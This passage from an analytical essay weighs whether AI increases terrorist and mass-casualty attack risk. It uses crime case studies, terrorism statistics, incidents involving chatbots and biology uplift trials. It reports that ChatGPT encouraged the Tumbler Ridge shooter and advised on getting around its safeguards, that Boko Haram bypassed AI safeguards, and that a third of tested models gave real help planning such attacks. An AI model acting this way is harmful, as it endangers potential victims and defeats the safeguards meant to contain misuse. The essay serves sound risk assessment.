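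Changing what customers believed about the risk cost much less. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people who looked for these services that using them was illegal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds, and it kept attacks on British targets flat for six months while they kept rising elsewhere. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped. Many customers had wrongly believed the services were legal, so they were probably easier to deter than people who knew they were committing a crime.

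### The Kia and Hyundai thefts

The United States never required immobilisers, and many Kia and Hyundai cars lacked them. According to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses associated with the anti-theft software* (2025), immobilisers were standard on only 26% of the two companies' 2015 model lines, compared with 96% for other manufacturers. The cars were easy to steal for years, but hardly anyone knew it, and before 2020 insurance claims for their theft were close to the national average.

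In 2021, teenagers in Milwaukee began filming themselves stealing the cars. Thefts of the two makes in the Milwaukee area rose 542% that year, according to *Challenging A Viral Vehicle Theft Dare* from NICB, the insurance industry's anti-crime bureau. The videos became popular nationwide around June 2022.

*Information Spread through Social Media and Engagement in Crime* (Rollins, 2024) compared thefts of these cars with thefts of other cars in 60 large cities. Rollins left out Milwaukee, Los Angeles and Denver, where the technique seems to have spread locally before the videos became popular. In the 15 months after June 2022, thefts of the vulnerable cars rose by more than 600% relative to other cars, or about 64,000 extra thefts. The rise was 55% larger in cities with more Facebook friendships linking them to Milwaukee, which supports the idea that the spread of information caused the increase.

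Most of the extra arrests were of men aged 18 to 25. Arrests rose less among men aged 26 to 35, who had previously been arrested for car theft at similar rates. Fortune (2023) reported that police in a dozen cities also linked the trend to a rise in juvenile arrests, though criminologists warned that inexperienced teenagers are more likely to get caught. Rollins found no significant change in other major types of crime, which counts against the idea that the car thefts fully displaced other crimes. But it isn't clear from the arrest figures how many of the thieves were new to crime and how many were existing thieves who stole more cars.

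The videos also gave people a new reason to steal, because thieves could win attention online by filming their thefts. The rise in thefts therefore overstates the effect of information alone. As a rough comparison, the Dutch study implies that removing an immobiliser's protection would about double a car's risk of theft, whereas thefts of Kias and Hyundais rose about sevenfold. The new motive may explain much of the difference, although the two countries and periods also differ in other ways.

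Hyundai and Kia began offering a software fix in February 2023, but theft claims kept rising until the middle of the year. By December 2024, claims for eligible cars had fallen 71% from their peak for Hyundai and 68% for Kia. The rate was still ten or eleven claims per 1,000 insured cars a year, more than three times the average for all manufacturers.

The fix can't have caused the whole decline directly. Cars that received it had 46% fewer theft claims than cars that didn't, but only 41% of the eligible Hyundais had received it by the end of 2024. A 46% reduction in 41% of the cars would cut thefts by about 19%, far less than the 71% decline. Cars without the fix were also stolen less often. Cars with the fix had 50% more vandalism claims, probably from failed theft attempts, and some thieves may have given up after such failures. The fashion for stealing these cars may also have passed,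 as Amodei thinks fashions in murder do.

### The release of Mirai

In 2016 three young men in the United States ran Mirai, a botnet, or network of remotely controlled hijacked devices, made up mostly of cameras, video recorders and home routers. In September the botnet hit the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with one of the largest denial-of-service attacks then on record. One of the three, Paras Jha, then posted the source code on a criminal forum, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Anyone who found the code could use it to run their own botnet.

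Copies of Mirai appeared quickly and had overtaken the original by the middle of October. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, identified 33 groups of control servers with no shared infrastructure, which suggests many separate operators.

The number of hijacked devices rose much less than the number of botnets. Antonakakis and colleagues found 200,000 to 300,000 infected devices in September, before the release, and a similar number for most of the following two months. Level 3, a network company that monitored the control servers, found that the total had more than doubled to nearly 500,000, according to SecurityWeek. The methods differ, and Antonakakis and colleagues' hourly count is less likely to include the same device twice. Both sources report many new botnets, but these competed for a limited number of badly protected devices. *The End of the Canonical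 IoT Botnet* (Böck, Sundermann and colleagues, 2023) also describes this competition. Almost a tenth of the control servers in Antonakakis and colleagues' data were targets of Mirai attacks.

The number of infected devices jumped to 600,000 at the end of November, after somebody improved a copy of the malware to infect another kind of router. It fell to about 100,000 by late February 2017. Deutsche Telekom had quickly repaired its customers' routers, and other network operators seem to have acted too. The number dropped by 98.5% on Telefónica Colombia's network, which had the most infected devices in September.

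The most damaging attack by a copy came on 21 October 2016. It disrupted Dyn, a company that helped direct internet traffic, and made Twitter, Amazon, PayPal and Netflix inaccessible to many people for hours. The main target was apparently Sony's PlayStation network. The attackers had made no detectable technical improvement to the released code, and one was a minor. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Individual Pleads Guilty to Participating in Internet-of-Things Cyberattack in 2016* states that the minor had been running botnets with others since about 2015, so the release probably gave existing offenders a much better weapon rather than making low-skill newcomers dangerous.

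It is harder to say how much the release increased the number of attacks. Antonakakis and colleagues counted about 15,000 attacks between late September 2016 and February 2017, but they began counting only three days before the release, so there is almost no earlier data to compare the total with.

Courts convicted the creators of the original Mirai botnet, but other people already had the code. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025) describes four descendants, run by different people, as still prevalent nine years after the original. They infect devices through newer weaknesses, so fixing the old ones did not stop them.

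### When attackers run out of time

Mirai's copies ran short of targets, but in other crimes there are far more targets than anyone has time to attack. The 2016 breach at the ride-hailing company Uber is an example. In *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, Sanabria (2026) recounts that two criminals hired a programmer to check a huge list of leaked login details and found more than 100,000 that worked. They ranked the companies they could get into by website popularity, and Uber ranked first. Before their arrest, they had used only one other set of login details.

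More than 99,990 working logins were left over. A tool that made the pair ten times faster might have given them 20 victims instead of two. This is volume uplift, and it would go to people who were already capable or could at least pay for a programmer. Nine more pairs of criminals would have had the same effect, so when targets are plentiful, both new attackers and faster ones add harm. Extra Mirai operators, by contrast, partly took devices from one another.

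The extra victims would probably have been less valuable than the first, because the criminals started with the most prominent company. Sanabria's account is also secondhand, and lack of time may not have been the only reason the criminals stopped at two. But the account suggests that counting vulnerable companies would greatly overstate how many attacks to expect.

### From quick crimes to demanding ones

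Before watching the Kia videos, viewers lacked only the knowledge of how to steal the cars, which were on ordinary streets and took little time to steal. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon also lacks a laboratory and the practice to use it, which advice alone doesn't provide. The sevenfold rise in thefts is therefore no guide to how much AI might increase such attacks.

Car theft and mass murder also differ in how many people are willing to commit them. Many young men will steal a car on impulse, for fun, if it's easy enough. We can't infer from these cases how many people would kill thousands of strangers if that became easier, and most who felt the urge would probably lose it during a project that took months.

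But the cases also weaken the argument that mass attacks are rare mainly because hardly anyone wants to commit them. Thefts of Kias and Hyundais were unremarkable for years because many people who were willing to steal them didn't know how, so the 2019 figures would have understated how many were willing. If having to learn a simple technique can prevent tens of thousands of thefts, the need for years of scientific training might be preventing at least a few mass murders. The historical record can't rule this out, because it comes almost entirely from a time when that training was necessary.

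Who gains from AI may depend on how much work it leaves for the user. Anyone using Mirai's code still had to set up servers, keep the botnet running and fend off rivals, which favoured people who had done it before. The Kia thefts required almost nothing beyond what the videos showed, so they attracted a much wider group. AI that helps with only some steps of a demanding attack would probably, like Mirai's code, mostly benefit people who could nearly do it already. As AI takes over more of the steps, the Kia thefts become the better comparison.

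Society also had time to respond to the thefts. They surged in Milwaukee a year before they spread across the country, and the companies then took another eight months to offer a fix. That delay was tolerable because each theft did limited damage. But the first successful attack with a contagious pathogen could kill huge numbers of people before anyone started working on a remedy.

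## Records of terrorism and mass killing, before and with AI

### Most attacks kill nobody

*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) analyzes a database of more than 28,000 terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to mid-2006. About 38% of the attacks killed or injured at least one person, and 32% killed at least one. The deadly attacks killed an average of 4.35 people each. The attack on New York on 11 September 2001 killed 2,749 people, about 7% of all deaths in the database.

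The death tolls of terrorist attacks that killed at least 12 people closely follow a power law with an exponent of about 2.4, so the number of attacks reaching a given toll falls by about 62% each time the toll doubles. Only 6% of deadly attacks killed that many people, but the fitted curve implies that they caused about 60% of the deaths. Among these attacks, the deadliest 1% would cause more than a quarter of the deaths. By comparison, the top 1% of Swedish violent offenders had 9% of the convictions. So the severity of terrorist attacks seems to have a much heavier tail than the number of violent crimes per offender.

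Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, estimated the chance that at least one attack from 1968 to 2007 would be as deadly as the September 11 attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people. They took 13,274 deadly attacks from that period, removed the New York attack, and fitted curves to thousands of random resamples of the rest. Under the basic power law, an attack that kills at least ten people has about a one in 2,800 chance of killing 2,749 or more. Nearly 1,000 attacks killed at least ten people, so the chance that at least one would be that deadly was about 30%. Two other curves that fit the data about as well gave 11% and 19%. A power law that could start at a different death toll in each resample gave 35%. The New York attack killed nearly six times as many people as the next deadliest, but by these estimates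 it wasn't a statistical outlier.

Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of another attack on the scale of September 11 between 2012 and 2021. Their three curves put it at 19–46% if the world had about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, as in 2007. The range was 4–12% with 400 attacks a year and 64–94% with 10,000. By most counts, no single attack in those years killed as many people. That is weak evidence against the forecasts, since even the highest estimate for 2,000 attacks a year was below 50%.

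Several statisticians published comments titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013). Mohler pointed out that the power law fits the middle of the tail better than its end. For attacks with explosives, a curve that bends at 80 deaths fits the deadliest 43 attacks better than the power law does, and cuts the estimated chance of an attack on the scale of 9/11 from 37% to about 4%. Mohler also doubted that one curve could cover every weapon. An exponent of 2.4 would imply a 1% chance that the deadliest attack in the data killed 37,000 people or more, which is hard to imagine with a knife or a gun.

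Cui, Rohe and Zhang tested the method on simulated data with known answers. In two of their six tests, intervals that should have contained the answer 90% of the time did so only 64% and 71% of the time. Schoenberg suggested that a thinner-tailed curve that seismologists use for earthquakes might make the 2001 attack an outlier after all.

In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard replied that flexible curves can easily overfit a few extreme cases. They also preferred the power law because researchers had proposed ways terrorism might produce one, though they acknowledged that those explanations are still disputed. The data support a heavy tail but leave the chance of a very large attack uncertain by up to a factor of ten.

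With a tail like this, AI would raise the risk of an extreme attack more by doubling the death toll of every attack than by doubling the number of attacks, though either change would double the expected number of deaths. Suppose the chance of an attack on the scale of September 11, 2001 is 30% over 40 years. Doubling the number of attacks without changing their severity would raise that chance to 51%. Doubling every death toll without changing the number of attacks would raise it to 61%, because about 2.6 times as many attacks would reach any given size.

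These calculations assume that the processes behind terrorism stay roughly the same, which Clauset and Woodard call unlikely in the long term. Nearly all the deaths in their data came from weapons that don't spread from one victim to another, so the curve can't show how many people a contagious pathogen would kill.

Some of the variation in severity comes from lasting differences between groups. *Quantifying the future lethality of terror organizations* (Yang, Pah and Uzzi, PNAS, 2019) presents a statistical model that infers a group's hidden capabilities from its attacks. With only a group's first 10 to 20 attacks, the model explained about 60% as much of the variation in later lethality as it did with the group's whole record. The police may therefore get some warning about a group that is becoming more capable, but they get none about somebody who plans a single attack.

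### Incompetence, other goals, or too few people

One explanation for the low death tolls is that most attackers are incompetent. The sociologist Charles Kurzman describes an example in *Why Is It So Hard to Find a Suicide Bomber These Days?*. Mohammed Taheri-Azar thought about an attack for months. He wanted a handgun, but gave up on the permit when he found that three friends would have to vouch for his character. In 2006 he drove into a crowd of students at the University of North Carolina instead, hoping to kill as many as he could. He injured nine people, killed nobody, and then phoned the police to turn himself in.

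An AI assistant could probably have given him a better plan, but someone who abandons a plan because of a form is unlikely to finish a year-long project, whatever advice he gets.

Ryan Brobst, in Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*, argues that AI is most likely to help terrorists by making ordinary attacks with guns and explosives more effective, because many of these attacks fail through incompetence and poor logistics. He compares the Boston Marathon bombing with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, and attributes much of the difference to the Oklahoma City bombers' better information. But he also says those bombers learned partly from military training, which a chatbot can't fully replace. Two attacks are also too few to separate the effect of information from that of other differences.

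The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen thinks incompetence can't fully explain why terrorist groups don't kill more people. *Terrorism Is Not Effective* compares these groups with individual mass murderers, some of whom killed dozens of people with little training, money or preparation. Groups that had years to prepare could have copied the deadliest of these individuals, but they rarely did. Stupidity or fanaticism might explain why one group chose poor methods, Gwern argues, but not why nearly all groups did for centuries. On this view, most terrorists have some goal that matters more to them than how many people they kill.

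*Terrorism Is Not About Terror* proposes that terrorists mostly want company and status. The essay relies heavily on the political scientist Max Abrahms, who listed ways terrorist groups fail to behave like rational political campaigners. They attack rivals who share their aims, reject generous compromises, and refuse to disband after governments have dealt with their grievances. Abrahms found that none of the 28 campaigns in one sample had achieved its policy goals by attacking civilians. A study of 648 groups found that 4% had obtained their strategic demands. Interviews and case studies suggest that many recruits join because of friends and relatives, and stay because the group gives them a sense of belonging.

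If Gwern is right, many terrorist groups would have little use for an AI system that offered them a deadlier method. But his comparison with individuals isn't quite fair, because he set typical terrorist attacks against individuals from a list of mass murderers ranked by number of victims. Most individuals who try to kill a crowd also kill few people. A group's failure to achieve its political goal also doesn't show that its members never wanted it, since people often sincerely pursue hopeless causes. And the social explanation fits lone attackers less well, since they have no comrades.

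Kurzman emphasises the shortage of willing recruits in both that article and his book *The Missing Martyrs* (2011). He calculated that Islamist terrorists had recruited fewer than one in 100,000 Muslims since 2001, despite constant appeals. American officials said that al-Qaeda used 19 hijackers on 11 September 2001 because its organiser couldn't find and send any more. Kurzman attributes the shortage partly to widespread opposition to attacks on civilians, and to competition from local militant groups that don't share al-Qaeda's global aims. He adds that much of the apparent support is superficial, like wearing a picture of Che Guevara.

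Kurzman's best evidence is that people hardly ever used the simple methods available to them. Among several million American Muslims, he knew of only Taheri-Azar and two possible imitators who had used a car as a weapon. A lack of ability can't explain such a small number, because almost any adult can get hold of a car.

Vehicle attacks later became more common. Gwern counts at least 84 deaths in the 2016 truck attack in Nice, and another truck attack killed 14 people in New Orleans in 2025. Driving hadn't become easier, so the change probably came from motive and imitation. Kurzman's figures therefore describe how many people were willing at a particular time, and that number can rise without new technology.

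A tiny share of a huge population can be a lot of people. Kurzman estimated that there were several thousand Muslim terrorists in the world, which is similar to the figure of about 8,000 people implied by Bostrom's guess of one in a million. But nearly all of the terrorists Kurzman counted wanted a political victory, so Torres would probably not expect them to press a doomsday button.

All three explanations are probably partly true. AI could help attackers overcome incompetence, but it would add less if few people are willing to kill, or if those who are have no interest in killing more people. Because simple methods are so widely available, intent seems to be the main limit on ordinary mass killing. We can't say the same of pandemics with much confidence, because someone who wanted to kill millions would have little reason to use a simple method like driving into a crowd.

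### Capable attackers and what held them back

A few attackers had much more ability than Taheri-Azar, but most of them killed fewer people than one would expect. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had tens of thousands of followers, hundreds of millions of dollars and recruits with scientific training. Yet its nerve-gas attack on the crowded Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people (Bergen, CTC Sentinel, 2026). The cult had trouble turning its laboratory work into an effective weapon, and it rushed the attack because it expected a police raid.

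Aum is probably the historical case in which AI could have made the most difference. The cult had intent, money and staff, and it failed partly because of technical problems that a good adviser might have helped to solve. It was also a capable actor, which makes it a better example than any lone amateur for people who worry mainly about AI giving more help to those who are already dangerous.

Bruce Ivins had more relevant expertise than anyone in Aum. He was a leading biological weapons researcher for the American government, and the FBI concluded that he alone sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He killed himself in 2008 before any trial, so no court tested the evidence. If the FBI was right, AI could have taught the attacker little, and lack of knowledge did not limit the death toll. Some of the letters advised the recipient to take penicillin, which suggests that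 the sender was not trying to kill as many people as possible.

Bergen compares Ivins with Omar Mateen, who had no training from a terrorist group and killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub in 2016. Mateen killed about ten times as many people as Ivins, who was an expert. The comparison shows that expertise is neither necessary nor sufficient for a massacre, but it doesn't show how many people Ivins could have killed if he had wanted to.

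Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had been a mathematics professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Over 17 years his bombs killed three people and injured 23. His isolation and his aims both limited the harm. He worked alone and by hand in a remote cabin, and he mostly chose individual victims. He wanted publicity for his ideas about industrial society and offered to stop killing if newspapers published his manifesto.

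Kaczynski is hard to place in the debate about whose uplift matters. He had the intelligence and patience for a very long project, but his academic skill was in mathematics, so he would have been a low-skill actor in biology. AI could help someone like him gain expertise outside his own field, and he would already have the persistence that most angry people lack. Such people are presumably rare, but each could be much more dangerous than the average person with the same intent.

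Even a large organisation that holds territory can struggle to make effective chemical weapons. Bergen writes that the Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and ruled more people than live in New York City, but produced mustard gas only at fairly low concentrations. Its predecessor, al-Qaeda in Iraq, set off a series of chlorine bombs, but according to the CIA officer who led operations against the network, the blast killed the victims, not the chlorine. Bergen concludes that the barriers to such weapons were very high, though he thinks AI and synthetic biology may now lower them.

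These groups had educated members. In 2006 Bergen and a colleague studied 79 terrorists behind five major jihadist attacks and found that all the masterminds had university degrees. More than half of the 79 had attended university, and more than half of those had studied science or technology. This is some evidence against Amodei's negative correlation, though his point about selection for skill applies to major attacks like these.

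### How many able people never attack

Aum, Ivins and Kaczynski are famous because they attacked. Estimating how often capable people attack also requires knowing how many could have attacked but didn't. For biological attacks, even specialists' estimates of that number differ by a factor of several hundred.

In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera reports 2026 interviews with people who have decades of laboratory experience. Two experts estimated how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes. One said up to tens of thousands, and the other said fewer than a hundred. Olvera uses the higher figure, but only as a rough order of magnitude.

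The anthrax letters are the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s that Olvera counts, and anthrax is a bacterium. So the people in these estimates have apparently carried out no fatal attacks with a virus. What we can infer from that depends on how many of them there are. Suppose one able person in 1,000 carried out an attack each year. Fifty able people would together carry out an average of about 1.25 attacks in 25 years, with a 29% chance of none. With 20,000 able people, the average would be 500 attacks, so a record of none would rule out that rate.

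The table shows the highest yearly rate consistent with no attacks in 25 years, using the usual 95% limit. The last column assumes that AI gives another 100,000 people the ability, and that they are as likely to attack as those who already have it.

| Able people | Person-years without an attack | Highest plausible rate per able person | Attacks a year from 100,000 more able people, at that rate |
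|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,250 | 1 in about 400 a year | 240 |
| 20,000 | 500,000 | 1 in about 170,000 a year | 0.6 |

These are upper limits, and the true rates are probably far lower. The calculation also assumes the number of able people has not changed since 2001. Even so, it shows why the disagreement over that number matters. If only a few dozen people have the ability, its scarcity could explain the lack of attacks, and AI could remove the one thing that has kept people safe. If tens of thousands have it, something else must be holding nearly all of them back, and it may also hold back people who gain the ability through AI.

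People may have practical reasons, not just moral ones, for avoiding biological weapons. Olvera argues that these weapons are bad for almost any practical purpose, because the attacker can't aim or time them and can't easily protect their own side. Someone with an ordinary goal would do better with a bomb or a cyberattack. Since AI makes those easier too, it may not make biological weapons any more attractive by comparison. This is a good argument about people with political or criminal goals, but it doesn't apply to the few whose goal is indiscriminate killing, and they are the people Amodei worries about most.

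The high estimate is also less reassuring if Amodei is right that experts are unusually unlikely to want to attack, because the newcomers might then attack at a higher rate than experts have.

### Attacks in which people used AI

On 1 January 2025, a Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside a hotel in Las Vegas. The driver, an active-duty US Army Special Forces soldier, shot himself just before the explosion, which caused minor injuries to seven other people. According to Brobst, law enforcement described the incident as the first known use of ChatGPT to build an explosive device.

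The police had evidence that the soldier asked ChatGPT questions, but it is much less clear whether the answers made any difference. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet and had warned him against harmful activities. As a special forces soldier, he probably also knew more about weapons than most people and could have found other sources. At most, ChatGPT seems to have slightly helped someone who was already capable, in an attack that killed nobody else.

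In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. Federal prosecutors said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. They also charged another man with supplying him with materials, so the program was at most one of several sources of help. The FBI linked the bomber to the view that it is better for people not to exist. His attack is a counterexample to Kaufman's expectation that people with such views would do nothing until killing everyone became feasible.

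The February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, is the case with the most public evidence about the shooter's conversations with a chatbot. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026), an investigation first published in Mother Jones, reports that ChatGPT's replies to the shooter included "You can still be twisted" and "Just be clever about it." According to a summary of the investigation in Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*, ChatGPT advised the shooter on how to get around its safeguards and obtain information about violent scenarios.

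Much else about the Tumbler Ridge case is still in dispute. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, claiming that the company failed to notify the authorities about the shooter's chats (Moon 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province's attorney general also said that OpenAI had refused to share the chat history (Weichel 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). OpenAI later lost its bid to keep the logs secret. Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter* describes a 90-page lawsuit that quotes from the conversations.

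The logs record what the shooter and ChatGPT wrote to each other, but they can't show what the shooter would have done without it. People committed school shootings long before chatbots existed, and Amodei uses them as an example of an attack that a disturbed loner can already carry out. If ChatGPT contributed, it may have done so by encouraging the shooter or sustaining a violent fantasy, rather than by supplying a missing skill.

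The lawsuit also raises the possibility that AI companies could prevent attacks. A company can read its users' messages and warn the police, whereas nobody can intervene if a shooter confides only in a notebook. If a warning would have stopped this attack, the shooter's use of AI created a chance to save lives that nobody took. It is as hard to establish whether a warning would have worked as whether the chatbot's replies did harm.

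### Boko Haram's use of AI

The most detailed evidence comes from Boko Haram, which was killing people long before it had AI. For *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the group in north-east Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The former members said both of the group's main factions used AI to plan attacks, maintain weapons, keep operations secret and review missions afterwards.

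ADF Magazine quotes Juelich's conclusion that the factions had "specialized units and internal training" for AI, and that users had bypassed some of the safeguards. Bergen adds that Islamic State members came to train the factions in person. None of this activity involved weapons of mass destruction.

The group's use of AI seems well established, since members of both factions gave similar accounts. Whether AI made the group more effective is less certain. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* reports one former fighter's claim that AI-assisted analysis had taught his faction to send smaller, better-coordinated units into battle instead of large numbers of men. But armed groups also learn such lessons from defeats, captured manuals and foreign trainers, and this faction had at least some of these.

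Another former member told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). An organisation that loses fewer skilled people to accidents keeps more of its experience. A count of successful attacks could easily miss this kind of uplift, which mostly benefits groups that already have experts.

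The interviewees may not be typical of the group, since they had all left it and were willing to talk. In MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), Juelich explains that such interviews required years of building trust. That probably made the answers more honest, but it also limited whom she could reach. Reports differ on when the interviews took place. The Washington Examiner gives 2025 and 2026, while Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) gives 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025. The dates matter because models improved so much over those years that help from an early one is a poor guide to what a current one could do.

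Brobst reports that Islamic State operatives have also asked AI for help with homemade bombs and with remote-controlled vehicles to deliver them, but he doesn't link this to any particular attack. There is no public record of anyone using AI to carry out a mass-casualty attack with a biological or chemical weapon. Refusals by AI systems are unlikely to be the only reason, because in a July 2026 test by Tech Against Terrorism, cited by Bergen, about a third of 27 models gave "real assistance" with making or planning such an attack.

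### Why the cases don't give a rate

The number of these cases will rise because more people are using AI in general, so a rise would not by itself show that AI is helping more attackers. If half of all adults used chatbots and attackers were no different, about half of attackers would have used one even if it had no effect on any of them. Investigators also now know to look for chat logs, so they will find cases they would once have missed.

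Calculating the rate of attacks among AI users with violent intent requires a count of those users, and nobody has a good one. The count would have to include people who lost interest, or whom a chatbot refused to help or talked out of violence, and they leave no attack to investigate. AI companies have some of the evidence in their logs, but violent fiction, idle curiosity and real planning can look much the same until somebody acts.

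Even with a perfect count of attacks, a moderate effect would take a long time to detect. Suppose a country had 20 mass killings a year and AI raised the number to 25. Chance alone would often move the yearly total by four or five. Researchers would need about seven years of records from before the change and seven from after it to have even odds of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, and other causes could change the number in the meantime. Death tolls would be even less informative, because one extreme attack can kill more people than years of smaller ones.

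The known cases are also of little use for testing Amodei's argument, because none of them shows an amateur succeeding at something that only an expert could have done before. They involve a soldier, an established armed group, and individuals who used AI in types of attack that people had already carried out without it. A single clear case of an amateur succeeding in this way would prove that it can happen, but the lack of one so far is little evidence of how likely it is. The models that might make it possible are very recent, and an attack that takes a year to prepare would hardly have had time to appear in the records.

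## Controlled trials of who gains from AI

Nobody can know what the attackers in these cases would have done without AI. Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets AI, can show how much difference it makes to volunteers doing a harmless task.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial from June to August 2025. Righetti, who built the population model described earlier, was one of the paper's senior authors.

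The 153 participants had at most two weeks of practical experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates and half came from the biological sciences, so they were more like Righetti's science graduates than Amodei's average person. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to a group that could use the internet and the best AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off, while the other 76 had only the internet. Each person worked independently, in four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions, and the people who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

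The main measure was whether someone finished the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on most other measures. On a task that involved growing cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, but this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because people who are ahead at one step will usually be ahead at the next.

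After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI probably helped a little, but the data are also consistent with AI having slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the pattern as a positive trend, which seems fair.

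### What nine successes can rule out

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of people would finish the core tasks without AI and 40% with it. Experts and forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

If, by chance, three more people had succeeded in the AI group and two fewer in the other, AI users would have succeeded 2.3 times as often as the other group. Even that difference wouldn't have been statistically significant.

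The trial rules out very large effects. If more than about 13% of such novices could finish the core tasks with mid-2025 models, a group of 77 would be very unlikely to produce only four successes, so the forecasters' 27% was much too high. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which also excludes the fivefold gain that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect that should concern safety researchers. But the trial doesn't prove that AI doesn't help, because the data are consistent with AI doubling the number of novices who could do this work.

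The 6.6% is arguably as important as the comparison, because it means that five novices taught themselves the core tasks in eight weeks without a teacher or AI. In the earlier worked example, only one adult in 10,000 was able to carry out an attack before AI. The trial doesn't contradict that, because Active Site supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, and it simplified and separated the tasks. Hong and colleagues warn that completing these tasks doesn't show that someone could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project. But the result suggests that part of what most novices lack is a laboratory and two free months.

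Hong and colleagues also checked whether AI helped some novices more than others, and found no significant difference by reasoning ability, biology experience or experience with AI. They could check this only on the cell-growing task, because too few people succeeded at the harder ones. A trial too small to detect an overall effect is usually far too small to detect a difference in that effect between subgroups.

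### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on biology tasks done at a computer. Ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between AI and the internet alone. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming skills typically did one longer task each, with AI access assigned at random. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

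AI raised average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an increase of about 3.5-fold. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI users as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

Novices with AI also outscored experts without it on three of the four tests with expert scores. On a test of virology troubleshooting, for example, the novices scored 28% and the experts 22%. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Much of the evidence also comes from the same ten people, and a few participants found some of the questions and answers online.

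AI made no clear difference on one long task, where people scored 53% with it and 58% without. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed most of what AI could contribute. If so, part of the gain elsewhere came from AI helping people find the right information rather than understand it. Refusals by some models and a missing instruction also affected the task, so its result is weak evidence.

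On many tests, the novices did worse than the AI models they used. For example, the best model scored 49% alone on a molecular biology test, while novices with AI scored 25%. The novices apparently overruled good answers or prompted the models poorly. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every uplift study include a condition in which AI works alone, which makes gaps like this visible.

Neither study gave AI to experts, so neither can show whether skill still matters once everyone has AI.

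### Why test scores may not reach the laboratory

The two studies' results may differ because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a movement that text can only describe.

Another explanation is that experts write the test questions and supply the relevant facts and correct terms, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice the problem, describe it and recognise a bad answer. Hong and colleagues found that the people who used AI most were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. AI users also lost some confidence in AI between the second and eighth weeks, while people without it became more convinced that it would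 have helped them.

The AI models made mistakes too. One of the tasks included a planning step that people could complete entirely on a computer, and the original analysis credited 56 members of the AI group with getting it right. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, of RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for that task in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026). They found that only 29 of the 56 had used a workable plan in their final attempt.

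Twelve people completed that task. If 56 people had a workable plan, about 21% of them managed the practical part, but if only 29 had one, 41% did. Poor hands-on skill was therefore a smaller obstacle than it first appeared. If all 60 people who got as far as choosing materials had received good advice and been equally good with their hands, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who noticed bad advice were probably also more careful in the laboratory.

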